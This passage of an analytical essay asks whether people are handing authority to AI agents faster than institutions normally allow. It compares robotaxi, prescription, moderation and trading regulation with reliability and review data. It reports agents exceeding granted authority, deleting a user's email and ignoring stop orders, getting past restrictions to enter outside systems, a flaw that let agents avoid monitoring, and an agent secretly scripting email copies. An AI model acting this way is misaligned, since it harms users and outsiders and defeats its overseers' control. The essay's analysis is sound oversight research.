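The reports that the Assembly paper describes don't include how often cars ask for advice, so driverless miles are a poor measure of the car's share of the decisions. A car that asks for advice once a month and one that asks several times a day could both drive a million miles without anyone on board.

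### How California takes authority back

Until 2026, the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, which it did to two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. In August 2023, days after Cruise got approval for round-the-clock commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. Cruise voluntarily halved its fleet under an arrangement with the DMV.

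On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict particular places, hours, road types or weather conditions instead. In November 2026 it restricted Waymo in this way, whose caution Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted with Cruise's record. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that Waymo began driving on California freeways in November 2025 and paused in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July.

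On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On November 11, the California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

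Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways because of repeated near misses in one kind of situation, despite the falling crash rate. It did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

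Liability rules are less developed. Police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no specified penalty. From 2028, cities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 if a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Prescription renewals in Utah

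Utah gave an AI system authority over prescriptions by agreeing not to enforce some of its own laws. A 2024 law lets the state make such agreements with companies that want to test AI services, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The first medical agreement, with Doctronic, started around the beginning of 2026.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes an AI system that can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mainly for chronic conditions. After a patient confirms that they are in Utah, the system reviews their past prescriptions, asks clinical questions, and either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

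Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI handles that category alone, and 10% of cases after that, according to Fortune (2026). During the first phase a clinician must authorise every renewal, so the AI only makes recommendations. Becker's described the pilot in January as operating "without physician involvement", but in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill order. Dating the transfer of authority from the announcement would therefore place it at least six months too early.

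TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to physicians, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate. The table converts these percentages into numbers of cases.

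| AI's choice | Physician's view | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Refer to a physician | Appropriate | 19.3 |
| Refer to a physician | Too cautious | 8.7 |

If the AI had acted alone, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that the physician wasn't ready to approve. Many of these might have been harmless, since the physician may only have wanted a recent lab result. Yesil (2026) reports in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, which would leave about two such renewals per 100 requests. The 97% figure comes from a blog and needs confirmation.

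The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated its disagreements with clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The sample was also small. The state has begun an independent review. Agreement, like any approval rate, is an imperfect measure because a physician who relies on information the AI gathered may not notice that it failed to ask about a new symptom.

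Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Doctronic's founders said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 dangerous ones. A 10% sample would include about 24 of these, so reviewers would probably discover the problem, but only after patients had received the drugs.

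### Objections to the Utah pilot

Utah's Medical Licensing Board says it learned of the agreement only after the fact, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens once the AI acts alone.

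The Inquirer reported that the five specialists overseeing the program were all from AI and none was a doctor. Michelle Mello of Stanford objected that the contract doesn't make clear how far Doctronic is accountable if an error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard and may provide money for an injured patient, but the state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it keeps to the contract.

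The state kept the pilot and removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October the state approved three more pilots, one of which lets an AI from Nolla Health choose among eight acne creams and gels and write new prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it is sent. For the next 400, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month.

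Nolla's threshold is lower than Doctronic's, which may be reasonable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met the licensing board beforehand, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The other two companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. This is a stronger safeguard than a case count alone, because a regulator can look at the results and refuse.

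### Automated content moderation in the European Union

European Union law requires online platforms to count some of their delegated decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's post must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation to find the post or decide what to do about it. All but the smallest platforms also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. In each entry, the platform labels the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

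*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements from about two months. Platforms reported detecting and deciding most cases automatically, but X, formerly Twitter, reported no automation. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compared 353 million statements from the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Both studies describe 2023, and current levels of automation may be quite different.

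Platforms can interpret the labels differently. Suppose a moderator removes a video and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One platform could report 10,000 fully automated decisions, while another could call them partially automated because a person judged the original. The same ambiguity arose with the approved plan in the sales tax session.

The database also leaves out decisions not to act. Suppose a program checks a million posts, removes 1,000 and refers 500 to moderators, who remove half of them. The database would contain 1,250 decisions, 80% of them automated, but the program would have decided alone on 999,500 of the million posts, or 99.95%. The law also exempts bulk commercial spam from the statements, and platforms probably automate more in that area than in most others.

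Online platforms had automated much of their content moderation long before the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act strengthened review of decisions after they are made, without requiring platforms to prove first that their software was accurate. Users can contest a decision, and a platform can't resolve their complaint by automated means alone. The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

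### Algorithmic trading after May 2010

Computer programs were placing a large share of US stock orders by May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators, in a joint report that September, traced part of the fall to a program selling $4.1 billion of stock futures for a fund. The program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

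Exchanges had already introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 wasn't large enough to trigger one. Five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly. In November it adopted a rule that makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed set limits or look like errors. Price bands for individual shares followed in 2013 and became permanent in 2019.

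The new controls didn't prevent every accident. In August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the next year under the rule on order checks. Normal caution was partly reactive here, because regulators let programs trade and tightened the limits after a crash exposed what was missing.

### Five features of institutional caution

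The four cases suggest five features that an outsider can look for:

- **Evidence before authority.** Someone tests the system on real or realistic cases before it acts alone.
- **Stages.** The system gains authority in steps, and each step has a condition.
- **A liable party.** A named person or company pays or loses a licence if the system causes harm.
- **Reporting.** The operator has to give a regulator or the public data on what the system does.
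- **Withdrawal after harm.** Someone with the power to reduce the system's authority uses it after harm or a clear warning.

| | California cars | Utah renewals | EU moderation | US trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before authority | Test miles, with a set minimum only since 2026 | Doctors check 250 renewals per category | Not required | No general test before 2010 |
| Stages | Three permits | Three phases | None | None |
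| Liable party | Manufacturer, with gaps in penalties | Doctronic, with disputed terms | Platform | Broker |
| Reporting | Crashes, failures and immobilisations | Monthly reports to the state | Each restriction of a post | Trade records |
| Withdrawal after harm | Cruise in 2023, Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 | Two drugs removed after objections | Reversal of single decisions on complaint | Automatic pauses since 2010 |

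A feature can be present and still be weak. California had stages from 2018 but set no minimum mileage for them until eight years later. The EU has the most detailed count of delegated decisions, but the count depends on labels that platforms choose. A researcher assessing a new case would have to record whether each feature exists, when it appeared and how demanding it was.

The time institutions take to grant authority to machines varies widely. California took nine years to go from its first testing law to passenger service in 2021, and another four to extend service to freeways. Utah went from a general law to AI-assisted renewals in less than two years, then kept doctors in charge of every renewal for at least six months. Institutions can withdraw authority much faster. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered the closed section of Route 101, but US regulators took five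 weeks to introduce the first new trading pauses and almost three years to introduce the price bands.

A long wait before a machine is given authority can reflect slow development as well as caution. California's robotaxis, for example, took years to become good enough to sell. A short wait isn't necessarily reckless if the system has handled many cases in that time, but even many cases can't reveal harm that takes longer to appear. A service that renews 1,000 prescriptions a day in one category would reach Utah's threshold of 250 in six hours. If a badly chosen renewal takes three months to harm a patient, none of the harm would be visible by then.

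## Which trends would show delegation outrunning caution

Regulators have sometimes tested machines before giving them authority, and have sometimes tightened the rules only after an accident. One hasty approval or one accident is therefore weak evidence that people are delegating to AI agents faster than institutions normally would. A sustained trend would be better evidence. Someone who claims that there is such a trend needs five premises:

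1. Agents' authority, weighted by what is at stake, is rising.
2. It is rising faster than agents' measured reliability.
3. It is rising faster than people's capacity to check the work.
4. Institutions don't withdraw authority after harm.
5. The rise isn't an artefact of new users, changed defaults or easier tasks.

The claim becomes much weaker if any of these is false. For example, if agents became reliable quickly enough, people could reasonably check less of their work.

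The 2026 Singapore Consensus provides a norm for judging such a trend. Its companion report on agents says people can relax approval requirements once agents demonstrate reliability, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". More than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to the Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so support for this standard isn't limited to those companies' critics. But the report doesn't specify how much reliability justifies how much autonomy, and the norm's existence doesn't show that anyone follows it. The contributors concede that governance lags behind the way autonomy is granted and adjusted.

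### A simple model of unchecked harm

An agent can improve while the harm it does increases. A simple model shows how:

expected unchecked harm = volume × unreviewed share × error rate × cost per error

Suppose the online shop's agent handles refunds, and the shop grows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds a month | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Share paid without review | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
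| Error rate | 5% | 4% | × 0.8 |
| Cost per error | $50 | $50 | × 1 |
| Expected unchecked harm a month | $1,000 | $2,000 | × 2 |

The agent's error rate per refund falls by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, but the expected harm doubles from $1,000 to $2,000. To keep the expected harm at $1,000, the error rate would have had to fall by 60%, to 2%.

The owner could reply that the harm per refund is still $1, so the trade-off is no worse if each refund is worth as much to the shop as before. That is a fair reply if the shop bears the loss, but it is less convincing if customers do, because they suffer twice as much harm and may get none of the savings. Anyone who claims that delegation has outrun caution therefore has to say whether they mean total harm or harm per action, and who suffers it.

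The model assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. If they catch only 60%, expected harm is higher in both periods, rising from $1,600 in the first to $2,800 in the second. That is a 75% increase instead of 100%, because the shop loses less when it gives up a weak check.

An average cost per error can also mislead. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the shop's errors cost $10 and the other one costs $100,000, for an average of about $110. If the shop had 40 unreviewed errors a month, every error would cost $10 in 96% of months, and an owner who judged by those months would put the average at $10 instead of $110.

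The model also puts authority and reliability on a common scale. The product of volume, unreviewed share and harm per error measures how much authority agents exercise, weighted by stakes. Total harm grows whenever this product rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

### Authority over high-stakes actions

If authority weighted by stakes is rising, agents should be taking a growing number of costly or irreversible actions that nobody approved individually. No organisation appears to publish a count of these actions over time. Stein found that tools that can change things rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But neither measure distinguishes an edit to a test file from a change to a payment system.

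Banks would be a good place to look. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that all major US banks use agents in areas such as wealth management and payments. Mistakes there can be expensive, but the report doesn't distinguish agents that summarise a client's portfolio from agents that rebalance it, which have far more authority.

The main objection is that agents have gained most of their freedom in work that people can easily undo. Research that Mastercard cited put agents' share of e-commerce at 0.2% by value, including purchases where a person may have paid. According to Reuters, US banks were blocking outside agents from customer accounts even before that summer's accidents at AI companies, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting them in "just too risky". On present evidence, it is plausible that delegation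 is outrunning caution in software and AI research, but there is little support for this in payments.

India's central bank published draft guidance in June that would have financial firms classify models partly by their autonomy and the actions they can take, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Regulators could make the trend in delegation visible by also having firms report how many actions in each class went ahead without individual approval. One possible threshold, proposed here, is a doubling within a year of unapproved actions in the highest-stakes classes at the same group of organisations.

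### Reliability compared with authority

An agent's average success rate is a poor guide to whether people can depend on it. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a shop's tasks. One always fails at the same 20%, so the owner can learn to give those tasks to a person. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so the owner can't predict which ones will fail.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such agents by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is

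(2p − 1)²

and its score is the average over all tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the other scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 research and office tasks. The other supplied 26 airline customer-service tasks, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

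Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any in the more open-ended research tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But on the research tasks, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, which leaves them unable to ask for help at the right moment.

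The results on rule-breaking are less discouraging. Newer models broke the benchmark's rules much less often, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score so that a good average couldn't hide a rare disaster. Agents may therefore have become safer to leave unsupervised even though the overall score hardly changed. Still, the severity scale weights the worst violations only four times as heavily as the mildest, while the actual harm can differ by a factor of thousands. A language model judged the violations, and the researchers tested only one agent program per benchmark.

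Two benchmarks can't show how often agents fail at work. The study supports the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy, but the argument about delegation depends on reliability also lagging behind authority, and nobody has measured reliability and authority on the same work. Under the model above, if authority weighted by stakes triples, the error rate has to fall by two thirds to keep harm constant. One possible test is to count reliability as lagging behind authority in a kind of work if, over a year, the error rate falls by less than is needed to offset the growth in authority.

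SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In 19.2% of test runs, agents acted outside the authority that users had granted them. This account is second-hand, and a single result can't show whether the rate is rising or falling.

The blog also gives the background to the earlier case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose agent deleted her email and ignored her orders to stop. She had run the same workflow on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed the mail to fit into the model's working memory. Yue had gathered evidence before granting authority, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, but under easier conditions than the agent then faced.

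### The capacity to check

Checking can fall behind because people review a smaller share of the work or because they review it less carefully. He and colleagues have the best evidence of a shrinking share. At one company, they found that the proportion of code changes with a human review fell from 89% to 68% as output tripled. By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that the review rate for non-AI code held steady at about 80% across 224 organisations.

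How much review is enough depends on the agent and the reviewers. Azevedo derives the smallest share of an agent's output that people must review to reach a target. If the agent is right in a share s of cases, reviewers catch a share c of the errors they see, and the target is for a share q of the final results to be right, that minimum is

(q − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time, reviewers catch 90% of errors, and the shop wants 98% of results to be right. Staff must then review 89% of the work. If the agent improves to 95%, they need to review only 67%. But if the volume of work also doubles, from 1,000 cases to 2,000, the number of reviews rises from 889 to 1,333, so reviewing takes 50% more time even though the agent's error rate has halved.

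If the reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the formula gives 133% for the original agent, which is impossible. Even if staff read everything, only 96% of the results would be right. A company in this position can't solve its problem by hiring more people who review in the same way. (Azevedo tested his theory mainly in simulations, and the formula assumes that errors are as common in the reviewed cases as in the others.)

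Companies can save effort by sending only doubtful cases to a person. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each system, they looked for the cheapest rule for deciding which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician, then tested it on held-back cases.

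GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. Sonnet 5 may have needed fewer because its stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. A company that replaced one model with another of equal accuracy could therefore run short of reviewers without delegating any new kind of work. The target was also low, since it allowed about a quarter of clinical audits to be wrong, and a higher one would presumably require more review.

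The main objection is that AI systems can do the checking. Anthropic's automated monitor checks every action on its main internal agent platform before execution. Automated review adds a great deal of capacity, but a single flaw can remove much of it at once, whereas a tired human reviewer compromises only their own approvals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

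Time to detection also measures capacity. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13 and that OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on July 19. At the speeds reported for coding agents, one agent could take more than 20,000 actions in eight days.

### Authority after the incidents of 2026

If institutions don't withdraw authority after harm, agents' access should stay the same from one incident to the next. Incidents disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026 were a test of this. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems because someone had mistakenly left an evaluation connected to the internet. In one, the model read a person's private information, and in another it deleted a business's records. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their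 instructions on US government websites, although Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports no sign that they disclosed nonpublic information. By October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The Institute for Security and Technology rated three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), it stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions. The incidents therefore aren't evidence of wider delegation, but the companies' responses show whether they restrict agents after something goes wrong.

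OpenAI did restrict its models. It halted development after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it halted training of its latest models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1 and barred internet access.

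Banks reacted too, although no bank had suffered such an incident. Reuters reports that several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the OpenAI models had got past their restrictions. Banks then limited what their own agents could reach, how long they could run and how much work they could do. They also reviewed ways to shut agents down and tested backup processes for work such as fraud detection. One source said the attack had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't show how many banks made each change.

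These reactions support the view that caution worked. Companies disclosed what had happened, stopped work that was earning money or might have earned it, and let outsiders look for weaknesses. The banks' response is the best evidence, because they accepted less useful agents after an accident at another company.

The same facts support the view that caution came only after harm. Outsiders had lost data and control of their systems before OpenAI tightened its defences, and the restrictions that followed the first incident didn't prevent the September one. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, and three weeks later METR and Redwood Research still hadn't verified its fixes for the flaws they had found. The company says it expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Nobody forced it to pause, and Condon reports that President Trump said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". In California,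 by contrast, a regulator decided when Waymo's cars had to leave the freeways and what the company must show before they return.

Taken literally, the premise that institutions don't withdraw authority after harm is false for OpenAI and for the banks in the report. The weaker claim that companies tighten limits late and loosen them again on their own judgement remains plausible. To test it, an observer would need to know which permissions a company removed, when it restored them and what evidence it had by then. Under the measure proposed here, authority counts as earned back only if someone outside the company has confirmed the repairs.

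Incident counts are hard to interpret. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an incident monitor entry whose summary is labelled AI-generated, gives over 300 reported incidents for July, nearly double the number for June. Hindustan Times quotes the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience as counting 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If both figures come from the same tracker, as seems likely, the rate had roughly halved between March and June before it doubled. The new peak was about 8% higher than the March one, while the use of agents probably grew much faster over the same period. The Hugging Face attack may also have made people more willing to report incidents and journalists more willing to cover them. The number of incidents per million unapproved actions would be far more informative,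 but nobody publishes how many unapproved actions agents take.

### Explanations other than wider delegation

The share of work left unreviewed can rise even if nobody becomes more permissive. Suppose people leave 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks unreviewed. If half of all tasks are easy, 40% of tasks go unreviewed. If three quarters are easy, 50% do. The increase is the same as in the model of unchecked harm, but here people treat each kind of task as they did before. Expected harm might rise very little, because errors on easy tasks are probably rarer and less harmful.

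New users can distort the figures in either direction. An influx of new Claude Code users would hide it if experienced users were becoming more permissive, while an increase in one-person projects on GitHub would make code review appear to decline.

Some increases in unapproved actions occur because a vendor changes a default, as Anthropic did in switching to auto mode, so that agents can do more without asking. This is a real increase in the agents' authority, but it isn't evidence that users trust them more. A careful study would attribute it to the vendor's decision.

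To rule out the artefacts, researchers would have to follow the same organisations over time, compare the same kinds of task, and record every change to the settings. The study by He and colleagues came closest to this, and its results suggest that review declined at that company because of the volume of work rather than special trust in AI. The minimum proposed here is a year of such records, to distinguish a trend from the temporary effect of a holiday or a product launch.

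### What would persuade both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept many of these findings and keep their thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of their thesis as a causal account of how AI and society affect each other, not a set of forecasts about particular impacts. They call this core "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. Rising total harm wouldn't refute it, because people also tolerate harm from other technologies they find useful.

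Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that organisations will demand evidence of reliability before they grant AI access to consequential decisions could turn out to be wrong. Both are among the Princeton researchers who found that reliability is improving slowly, so the two sides need not dispute that finding. If reliability does improve slowly, their account implies that high-stakes authority should spread slowly too. The Princeton paper attributes the wide adoption of unreliable coding assistants to human review of the output before it takes effect. If people stop reviewing and agents remain about as unreliable as they are now, that explanation no longer works.

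Neither side has agreed to a test, so these are proposals. It would count heavily against the normal-technology view if, for at least a year, the same organisations let agents take more high-stakes actions without approval, errors on those actions didn't fall enough to offset the increase, and the organisations kept the permissions after harm occurred. It would count heavily against the expectation that competition will override caution if organisations widened permissions only after collecting results from similar work, and if companies that still required approval for costly actions remained competitive with rivals that had dropped it. Both tests concern what organisations do, so neither side could dismiss the results by disputing forecasts of model capabilities.

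Waiting for a trend is risky. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley quoted in Hindustan Times, warns that events like those of 2026 could easily occur in financial markets. If a single failure there did more harm than all the earlier ones combined, a graph of average harm would look reassuring until it happened. Near misses are therefore worth recording too. In November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

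The table sets out what each measure would have to show. The entries under "What would count against it" are proposals.

| Measure | What ordinary caution predicts | What would count against it | Latest reading | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions without individual approval | Slow growth, after growth in work that is easy to undo | The number doubles in a year at the same organisations, with no evidence on error rates | 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's February study were irreversible, approved or not | Poor: one company, one date, rated by a model |
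| Money that agents spend without approval | Small sums until agents prove reliable | Spending under standing limits grows faster than errors fall | Agents' share of e-commerce was 0.2% by value, including purchases that people paid for | Poor: research that a card company cited |
| Reliability on repeated tasks | Improves before authority widens | Authority grows by a larger factor than errors fall | Small gains over 24 months, with fewer rule violations (Rabanser and colleagues) | Good for two benchmarks, unknown for real work |
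| Share of work that people review | Falls only where mistakes are cheap | Falls as much for high-risk work as for the rest | From 89% to 68% of code changes at one company (He and colleagues) | Good records, but one company and no split by risk |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Holds steady as volume grows | Falls for two quarters in a row | No series from real workplaces. Reviewers refused 45% to 76% of bad requests in an experiment (Hossain and colleagues) | Poor: 80 volunteers with nothing at stake |
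| Access after an incident | Companies cut it and restore it on evidence | Companies restore it before an outsider confirms the repairs | OpenAI resumed training after 11 days with internet access barred. Some US banks cut their agents' access (Reuters) | Fair: company statements and unnamed sources |
| Incidents per million unapproved actions | Falls as controls improve | Rises for a year | Rate unknown. Reports reached 11.3 a day by August 7, from a peak of 10.5 in March (Hindustan Times) | Poor: depends on publicity and has no denominator |
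| Unreviewed share among the same users, tasks and settings | Little change in costly work | A rise that lasts a year | No published series | Missing |
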